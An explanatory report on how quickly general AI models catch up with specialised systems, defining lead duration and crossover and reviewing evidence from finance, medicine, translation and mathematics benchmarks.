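# How quickly general AI models catch up with specialised systems

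## What does it mean for a general model to catch up with a specialised one?

A specialised AI system, or specialist, is one that its developers trained, retrained or engineered for a single field or task, such as reading financial news, answering doctors' questions or forecasting the weather. A general model is one that its developers trained for many tasks and that people can use in any field, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "narrow AI" for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A medical model that answers any clinical question is too broad to count as narrow AI, but it is still a specialist because its developers aimed it at one field.

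Specialised systems have often been the best in their field until a general model equalled them. How long that takes matters to anyone who pays for a specialised system, because they have to get their money's worth before a general model can do the same work. It also matters to some people who worry about the dangers of general AI and propose narrow AI as a safer substitute. Using narrow AI instead would mean giving up little capability if specialists stay ahead for decades, but a great deal if they fall behind within a year.

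### How developers build and test a model

The first stage of building a modern language model is pretraining. Developers run a very large and varied body of text, often with images and sound, through a neural network and adjust its numerical settings until it predicts that material well. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from nothing costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pretraining is called a base model. People who build specialised models use the term more loosely, for whatever trained general model they start from, and this looser sense is the useful one for comparing specialised models.

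Developers then post-train the model by training it further on examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks, grading the attempts and reinforcing what worked. This stage takes less computation than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

A finished model usually runs inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that gives it instructions, tools, files and memory. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness by three procedures that determine what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when the work stops. An agent is then one model combined with one harness, and any score measures the combination.

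A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test tasks with known answers or a grading scheme. Benchmark scores make it possible to say that one system is ahead of another, but they also cause most of the difficulties in determining when a general model caught up with a specialised one.

### Four kinds of specialist

Some developers train a specialised model from scratch on data from its field. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes one for finance, with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Bloomberg combined 363 billion tokens, or word fragments, of financial documents with 345 billion tokens of general text, so nearly half the data came from outside finance. Bloomberg reasoned that general models could not replace specialised ones, because smaller specialised models in science and medicine had beaten general models in those fields.

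Continuing to pretrain an existing base model on text from the field is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024), most developers of financial language models built on an existing model, and only a few started from scratch.

A developer can also specialise a base model without changing the pretraining text, by post-training it on the field's tasks, such as exam questions with worked answers or graded attempts at a diagnosis. UltraMedical, a medical version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1, is one such specialist.

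Finally, a company can build a product around a general model, adding retrieval (a search through trusted documents whose results go to the model along with the question), tools and instructions suited to the field. The specialisation is then in the harness. OpenEvidence, which answers physicians' clinical questions with cited sources, is specialised at the product level. Such a product can change from one week to the next under the same name. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a date, 15 June 2026, to identify the version of OpenEvidence it tested, because the service had no version number. Unlike a model with fixed weights, a product does not give general models a fixed level of performance to match, so its score needs a date.

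Real systems often mix these routes. A company may continue a base model's pretraining, post-train the result and then wrap it in retrieval.

Some specialists also work on data other than text. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. By the definition above it is a specialist, because its jobs all lie within molecular biology. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several of those jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing peptides. AI weather models take in a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and predict the same grid some hours later. There is no natural way to give a language model the same test as these systems, because it would have to handle a huge quantity of numbers as text or write a program that makes the predictions. A language model that merely calls the specialist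 as a tool has not caught up with it.

### Lead, crossover and lead duration

Let *s* be the specialist's score on some test, and let *g(t)* be the best score on that test of any general model released by date *t*. Then:

- The lead at date *t* is *s* − *g(t)*.
- The crossover is the first date on which *g(t)* equals or exceeds *s*.
- The lead duration is the time from the specialist's publication to the crossover. It is zero or negative if a general model was already level or ahead on publication day.
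- A standing lead is one that has not ended, so that only a minimum duration can be given.

For most purposes, it is better to measure a specialised model's lead in months than in points. Ten points on an easy test are hardly comparable to ten points on a hard one, but a lead of fourteen months means the same thing in any field, so many leads can be pooled.

An invented example shows how the measure works. A company builds a specialist for tax law and tests it on 1,000 questions.

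| Date | Event | Specialist | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Development starts | none yet | 55% |
| January 2025 | The company publishes the specialist | 80% | 68% |
| July 2025 | First customers use it | 80% | 74% |
| November 2025 | A new general model appears | 80% | 79% |
| March 2026 | Another general model appears | 80% | 83% |

The lead is 12 points at publication and the crossover comes in March 2026, so the lead lasts 14 months counted from publication. It lasts 26 months counted from the start of development, or 8 months counted from the first customers.

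Each of these clocks is useful for a different question. Outsiders can usually find the publication date, so it is the best choice for comparing many systems. The development clock matters to someone deciding whether to start building a specialised system, because general models keep improving during development. In the example, they gain 13 points before the specialised system appears. The customer clock measures how long the company can charge for having the better system.

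The gaps between the clocks can be large. The latest documents in BloombergGPT's financial training data date from July 2022, and Wu and colleagues published their paper in March 2023, so at least eight months passed between the end of data collection and publication, not counting the time spent on planning. The customer clock may have no visible start. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains*, Bloomberg did not release the model for public use because of concern about data leakage.

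Small changes to the table produce the other cases. If no general model had passed 79% by October 2026, the specialist would have a standing lead of at least 21 months. If a general model had scored 81% in December 2024, the lead duration would be minus one month, and the specialist would never have led. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of this second case. It compares UltraMedical with its general counterpart in the Llama 3.1 family on two new tests of medical jargon, and the general model did better on both. The result covers one pair of small models and a narrow skill, but it shows that training for a field does not guarantee a lead in it.

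A crossover date is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000). The general model that scored 79% in November 2025 may therefore have been just as good as the specialist, in which case the lead lasted ten months rather than fourteen. Testers also often evaluate a general model some time after its release, so the test date is only the latest possible date for the crossover.

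### What counts as a fair crossover

A crossover is fair if both systems took the same test with the same access to tools, and if nobody had trained the general model for that test.

For two results to come from "the same test", the questions must share a source and format, and the answers must be graded the same way. Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, without telling the physicians which system wrote each answer. OpenEvidence beat three frontier models, and on accuracy it won 25 percentage points more of the comparisons than it lost. An earlier study had found general tools ahead of specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. Its questions came from a company version of ChatGPT, and 12 reviewers from one institution graded each answer separately against a rubric. Each side therefore did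 well on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for the Feng study and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. On questions from HealthBench, an independent set, OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to 14 points. These results are fair evidence that OpenEvidence was ahead, though the size of its lead is somewhat uncertain.

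Whether a general model has caught up can depend on the format of the test. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them, and the two largest drops were for Google's MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the only medical specialists in the group. A specialist could therefore be level with a general model on multiple choice and well behind it on free answers. Claiming that a general model has caught up across a whole field requires results from several tests.

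The condition about tools is needed because a harness can raise a score without any change in the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. A comparison between a specialist in its best harness and a general model in a plain one could easily show a lead that came entirely from the harness.

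Studies disagree about how much the harness usually matters. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, but only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task, though one of its three models lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness. Older models may be more sensitive to the harness. In the figures that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects, the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6%. These figures come from different sources, so they deserve less weight than the controlled runs. Even so, a lead of a few points between systems in different harnesses is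 weak evidence about the models.

For a product such as OpenEvidence, the harness is what is being tested, so removing it would make no sense. The general model should get the ordinary tools that its users have, as it did when Feng and colleagues switched on web search for all three frontier models. A general model in a harness built for medicine would itself be a medical specialist, so its win would not count as a crossover.

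Training for the test can also distort the comparison. A model's score is too high if its training data includes the questions or their answers, a problem Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. A subtler problem is that developers who know the format in advance can prepare for it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that strong results on announced tasks can reflect engineering for a known target rather than broad ability, and that the tasks may end up in training data after release. Preparing for the field's tasks is legitimate for a specialised system, since that is what makes it specialised, but it defeats the purpose for a general model, because the question is whether general ability is enough. Neither system should be trained on the actual test questions.

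Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, which suggests prior exposure, although they could also have guessed some questions from unusual answer choices. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so contamination, though probably present, does not account for their scores.

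### Accuracy, cost and speed

A general model can match a specialised model's accuracy and still be too expensive, too slow or impossible to use where the work takes place.

For example, hospitals generally may not let patient records leave their control. Nananukul and Kejriwal observe that a small model with downloadable weights can run on hardware a hospital already owns, at far lower cost per query. In their multiple-choice tests of September 2026, one of two closed general models, Qwen 3.7 Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna, had the top score on each of the four exams, so general models had passed the medical model MedGemma 27B on accuracy. But MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, still scored higher overall than the general models Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and Mistral Large 3 (675 billion). The closed models' higher scores may not matter to a hospital that has to run everything on its own machines.

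Systems with similar scores can also differ widely in cost. Users of commercial models generally pay by the token, and Vats and Golev found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

In the tax example, suppose the specialist costs one cent per question and the general model of March 2026 costs twenty. A firm with a million questions a year would pay $10,000 for the specialist and $200,000 for the general model, which is three points more accurate. The firm might well keep the specialist until the general model's price came down, so the crossover on cost could come years after the crossover on accuracy. Speed can also delay a switch, because a general model that takes a minute to answer can't replace a system that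 has to respond while a customer is on the phone.

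## How long did specialists lead in finance, medicine and translation?

### Finance

Bloomberg published BloombergGPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It had collected 708 billion tokens of financial and general text and trained the model on 569 billion of them. Training took 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips and used about 2.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly three-quarters as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

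Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with three general models that anyone could download: GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points and the best of the others averaged 54.4. But none of the three was a frontier model at the time, and the comparison did not include GPT-4.

In May 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* Bloomberg had not released its model, so they ran GPT-4 on the same public tests and took Bloomberg's scores from its paper. The figures below are rounded, and higher is better.

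| Test | Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Judge whether a news sentence is good or bad for a company | 51 | 86 |
| FiQA | Judge the sentiment of financial headlines and posts | 75 | 88 |
| Headlines | Identify what a headline reports about the gold price | 82 | 86 |
| Named entities | Mark people, places and organisations in loan agreements | 61 | 57 |
| ConvFinQA | Answer chains of arithmetic questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |

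GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, while BloombergGPT kept a small lead on the fifth, marking named entities. GPT-4 was released about half a month before Bloomberg published, so the lead duration on those four tests is about minus half a month. On ConvFinQA, even the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had sold to developers since 1 March, scored about 60.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams may have used different prompts or selected different test items. That could explain the four-point difference on headlines, but hardly the 33-point difference on ConvFinQA. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the test items, since several of the tests had been online for years.

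BloombergGPT may have had a real lead on Bloomberg's internal tasks, such as judging the sentiment of news about a particular company. Bloomberg reported that its model beat the three open models on these tasks by much wider margins than on the public tests, but nobody outside the company could try GPT-4 on them. The finance result therefore covers one specialist on five public tests. It shows that a large investment in a field's own data can fail to produce any lead, but it can't establish how long a specialist's lead typically lasts in finance.

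Much smaller specialists did better. On the headlines test, a classifier trained on the test's own practice examples had scored about 95 before either model existed, well above both. A system that only has to sort headlines into a few categories can score higher after training on a few thousand labelled examples than BloombergGPT did after training on 363 billion tokens of financial text.

### Medicine: the MedQA exam

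Medicine has a longer series of specialised systems to compare, because developers kept reporting results on the same exam, MedQA. It consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The standard test has 1,273 questions, usually with four options each, and about 60% counts as a pass.

Google's Med-PaLM was the first model to pass by a clear margin. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Google made it by tuning Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, on medical instructions. Google followed it with Med-PaLM 2 and then Med-Gemini, a medical version of its Gemini models that could search the web. The table gives each specialist's score on MedQA and the general model that overtook it.

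| Specialist | Published | Score | General model that passed it | Date | Lead duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | 26 December 2022 | 67.2% | GPT-4, 81.4% | 14 March 2023 | 2.6 months |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 16 May 2023 | 86.5% | GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2% | 28 November 2023 | 6.4 months |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 16 May 2023 | 86.5% | o1-preview, about 95% | 12 September 2024 | at most 16 months |
| Med-Gemini | 29 April 2024 | 91.1% | o1-preview, about 95% | 12 September 2024 | at most 4.5 months |

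Med-PaLM's lead of 2.6 months is the easiest to put dates on, but it was a lead only over general models that the public could use. Flan-PaLM, a general model that the public could not use, had scored 67.6%. Microsoft researchers published GPT-4's score six days after the model's release. They included five worked examples in the prompt and did no medical training.

Med-PaLM 2 has two rows because it is debatable whether GPT-4 with Medprompt counts as a general model. Medprompt is a prompting method that doesn't change the model's weights. For each exam question, the software adds similar questions from MedQA's practice set to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. A user could apply the same method in another field, which is why *From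 Medprompt to o1* treats the result as a success for a generalist model. But the software draws on practice questions for this very exam, and most doctors using a chatbot would have nothing similar.

On a stricter reading, the crossover came when a general model beat 86.5% with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview had done so by September 2024, but another general model may have done so a few months earlier. Sixteen months is therefore an upper limit, as is Med-Gemini's 4.5 months.

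The starting date is also debatable. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, with a score of about 85%. Counting from the announcement adds two months to each estimate of how long it led. However, Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4, without its post-training, and found that it scored 86.1%. That differs from Med-PaLM 2's published score by five questions out of 1,273, which is well within chance. OpenAI may therefore have had an unreleased general model as good as Med-PaLM 2 before Google published its paper.

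On this exam, specialists led for between two and a half and sixteen months. Google built all three specialist systems, so the durations reflect the race between Google and OpenAI as much as they reflect medicine. MedQA has also become too easy to separate good systems. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a comparison on 500 MedQA questions in which three general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4% and two clinical products scored 88.4% and 89.6%. To find out whether specialised medical systems lead today, researchers have had to use the questions that doctors ask at work.

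### Medicine: the dispute over clinical tools

That comparison comes from *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which set off a public dispute between academics and the companies that sell clinical AI. In the first version of the study, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of the medical reference work UpToDate. The researchers, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, then added newer general models and a test with human graders. *Nature Medicine* published the revised study on 12 June 2026.

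The revised study has three parts. MedQA tests medical knowledge. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of conversations about health, with rubrics that physicians wrote for grading the replies. The third part uses 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's private version of GPT. Three physicians, randomly assigned from a group of twelve, graded each answer to these queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

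| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | Real queries, 100 (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models came out ahead on all three parts, though by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, a negligible difference. On the real queries, all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the study. Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, did about as well as the two clinical tools.

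The physicians' grades also suggest why the products did worse. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge". UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts, but in optional comments on low-scoring answers, the physicians mentioned a safety-critical omission twelve times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. However, the researchers sorted those comments into categories afterwards, and the physicians did not comment on every answer.

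#### The objections

One of the journal's reviewers thought the original version had "fundamental flaws". It had no human graders, and an OpenAI model had graded answers on OpenAI's own benchmark, including some from another OpenAI model. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so the general models could have been trained on them. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical products' websites by hand but had used an API (a direct software connection) for the general models, which avoids hidden instructions and length limits.

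The revision addressed some of these problems. The 100 real queries had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. Three models from different companies replaced the single grader on HealthBench, although they were the same three models being tested. The reviewer still wanted the physicians' grades to be the main evidence and HealthBench to be supplementary, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed. That seems right, because the HealthBench gap of 14 to 25 points between OpenEvidence and the general models, though the study's most dramatic result, is also its least trustworthy.

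The test dates also make the lead harder to measure. The *Peer Review File* shows that the researchers collected some of the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025, and the general models' answers in February 2026. OpenEvidence's answers on those two tests are about five months older than its rivals'. All systems answered the real queries in February 2026, so that comparison doesn't have this problem. The first version of the study also found the clinical tools behind the general models of autumn 2025, so the gap in dates probably inflated the margins without reversing the order.

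OpenEvidence responded much more harshly, writing to *Nature Medicine*'s editors to demand a retraction and a public apology, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its API to build a competing in-house product and the company had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose developers had chosen to leave them out.

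The contamination complaint is fair for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't apply to the real queries. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not been open about how they chose those queries. UpToDate's owner objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, still found the real queries the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that general models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them when physicians grade an answer as a whole.

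#### The evaluations that put specialists ahead

Palmer reports that three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The result was the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington. OpenEvidence beat Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five measures, including accuracy and the quality of sources. The company ran the survey and supplied the questions, but the researchers fixed the analysis plan in advance.

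OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts and may have been used to its style of answer. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin was 34 points among account holders and 23 points among the others, so familiarity may have helped but does not explain the whole result. Answer length may also have affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on every measure. But OpenEvidence still won on accuracy by 17 points when its answer was the shorter one.

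Stronger evidence for the specialised systems comes from a group that no clinical AI company had approached or paid to run a test. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice, and physicians wrote 1,000 variants of them. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do. The researchers could then count how often a system's advice could lead to severe harm, either by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something essential.

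In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a system that lists more of the necessary steps has an advantage. When the researchers prompted the systems to be complete, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools still led as a group.

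The study also checked for memorised answers. Wu and colleagues kept some of the cases private and deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Both models did almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. No system in the main comparison showed that pattern.

Another recent test favours specialists, though more weakly. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first with a score of 0.563 out of 1. OpenEvidence came second with 0.449, barely ahead of the general model Kimi K3 at 0.446. The graders gave credit for naming the guideline behind an answer, usually a Chinese one, even though the prompts had not asked for it. That probably helped systems built to cite sources.

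#### Why the results differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 100 queries to a hospital's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence | 100 requests for specialist advice, plus 1,000 variants |
| Grading | 12 physicians score each answer alone | 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialty | Scores based on physicians' ratings of possible actions |
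| Access to clinical tools | By hand, through websites | API | API |
| Date of answers | February 2026 for the real queries | June 2026 | May and June 2026 |
| Role of clinical AI companies | None | OpenEvidence supplied questions, ran the survey and paid graders | Four companies gave API access |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The most obvious explanation is that the questions came from different sources. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence set were far longer. Doctors presumably also choose the tool they think suits the question. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

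But the source of the questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because two of the studies used questions from HealthBench and still got opposite results. OpenEvidence was at least 14 points behind every general model when Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models grade the answers against rubrics, but it was ahead when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers in pairs. Using AI models as graders does not by itself explain the reversal, since AI judges also generally ranked OpenEvidence first when they repeated the paired comparisons on OpenEvidence's own questions. Other possible explanations are the rubrics, the different samples and the nine months between the two sets of OpenEvidence answers, during which the product could have improved a lot.

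The method of access may also affect scores. Wu and colleagues tested several clinical products by hand as well as through their APIs, and wherever they had both results, the product scored lower by hand. They ran the two kinds of test up to two months apart, so updates might account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that typing queries into a website could have lowered the scores of OpenEvidence and UpToDate in the *Nature Medicine* study.

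Improvements in the products between February and June 2026 may explain some of the conflict between the results, since OpenEvidence could have been behind in winter and ahead by summer. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because results from different tests already conflicted in December 2025. That month, the first version of the NYU study had general models ahead, while an early version of the NOHARM study had a medical specialist narrowly ahead, as a reviewer notes in the *Peer Review File*.

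Clinical tools therefore still seem to give more complete and safer advice than general models on complicated cases, but they probably have no lead on the short questions that doctors put to a general chatbot. It is hard to say how long the lead on complicated cases has lasted, because the products have no fixed versions and nobody has given the same private questions to the same products at regular intervals. For the same reason, we can't tell from these studies whether the lead is growing or about to end.

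### Translation

Translation is a better field for dating when general models overtake specialised systems, because researchers have held a contest in it every year since long before ChatGPT. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives all systems new texts to translate, so they are unlikely to have seen the answers, and has people judge many of the results. In recent years the organisers have also collected translations from general language models, whether or not their developers entered the contest.

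Before 2023, the best translation systems were specialised models trained on sentences paired with their translations. The most ambitious was Meta's NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), released in July 2022. Its largest version had 54.5 billion parameters and translated between about 200 languages, many of which had little text online.

GPT-4 caught up with the specialised translation model NLLB in some languages within eight months of NLLB's release. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat NLLB in 41% of the language directions tested. The comparison favoured GPT-4, because the study used a version of NLLB with only 1.3 billion parameters. *ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, on about 200 languages and found that it did worse than dedicated translation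 systems in 84% of them. It was competitive in languages with plenty of online text, such as French, but poor in those with little.

The lead therefore ended at different times in different languages, so a single duration for NLLB would be misleading. In March 2023 it was already behind GPT-4 in some major languages, but a user who needed a rare African language still had good reason to prefer it.

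WMT's organisers subtitled their 2023 findings "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". A year later, human judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model that Anthropic had released in June 2024, first in nine of eleven language pairs. Its competitors included Tower, which the translation company Unbabel had made by training one of Meta's general Llama models on translation. Tower had led the preliminary ranking, in which software scored the translations.

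The same thing happened in 2025. Tencent's translation model, built on its small general model Hunyuan-7B, came first in 30 of 31 language pairs in the automatic ranking. In the human evaluation, which covered about half of those pairs, Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro most often ranked at the top.

The human results deserve more weight. Many developers of translation systems use scoring software during training or to choose among candidate translations, which favours translations that score well. The automatic ranking then overstates how good those translations are to a reader. In most of the language pairs, human judges rated Tower and Tencent's model below general models that were already on sale when the contests took place, so the specialists had no lead there. Tencent's result is still impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters, which costs far less to run than Gemini 2.5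 Pro.

WMT results suggest that general models overtook the best dedicated systems of the older kind in the major languages some time between the 2023 and 2024 contests. The commercial services may have been the strongest of those dedicated systems, but the results don't show how long they led. The organisers list them under code names such as "Online-B", and the companies update them without announcing versions, so there is no publication date to count from. The contest also covers only a few dozen language pairs a year, which leaves out most of the languages where NLLB's lead probably lasted longest.

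## How long did specialists lead in mathematics and programming?

Grading is much less of a problem in mathematics and programming than in medicine, because a computer can check a numerical answer, run a program against test cases or verify a formal proof. The main difficulty is that a specialist and the general model that overtook it were often given different tests.

### Minerva

Google published Minerva, a specialised mathematical model, in June 2022. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built it by continuing the pretraining of PaLM, Google's general language model at the time, on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). They kept the formulas in the web pages instead of stripping them out with the rest of the pages' code. Minerva had no calculator or other tools.

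The main test was MATH, a set of about 12,000 school-level competition problems. In the table below, "voting" means the model answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted.

| Model | Parameters | MATH, one attempt | MATH, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 1.5% | – |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |
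| OpenAI davinci-002 | – | 19.1% | – |
| GPT-4 | – | 42.5% | – |

The extra training helped the smallest Minerva outscore a PaLM model more than sixty times its size on these problems. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, the largest Minerva gained only about two points over PaLM.

*Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) quotes GPT-4's score of 42.5% from an earlier paper. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so Minerva's lead on single attempts lasted at most eight and a half months. Minerva scored higher with voting, at 50.3%, but that used 64 attempts per problem, while GPT-4 had one. Voting added 17 points to Minerva's score and would probably have helped GPT-4 too. However, the MATH problems had been public since 2021, so contamination may have raised GPT-4's score.

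### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets pre-university students six very hard problems, worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems: AlphaProof for algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters. The network takes in an unfinished proof, suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the most promising steps in Lean and continues from the result.

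AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. It then learned by trial and error. Few problems had been written in Lean, so the researchers had a version of Gemini translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so even mistranslated problems gave it practice. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem during the contest and trained on those.

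AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts about a figure from fixed rules. When the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes an extra point or line that might help. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

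Much of the strength of such systems seems to come from the engine, and the language model may have contributed less than those figures suggest. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a solver that added points at random solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. With simple rules for choosing the points, it solved 28.

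AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on others. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

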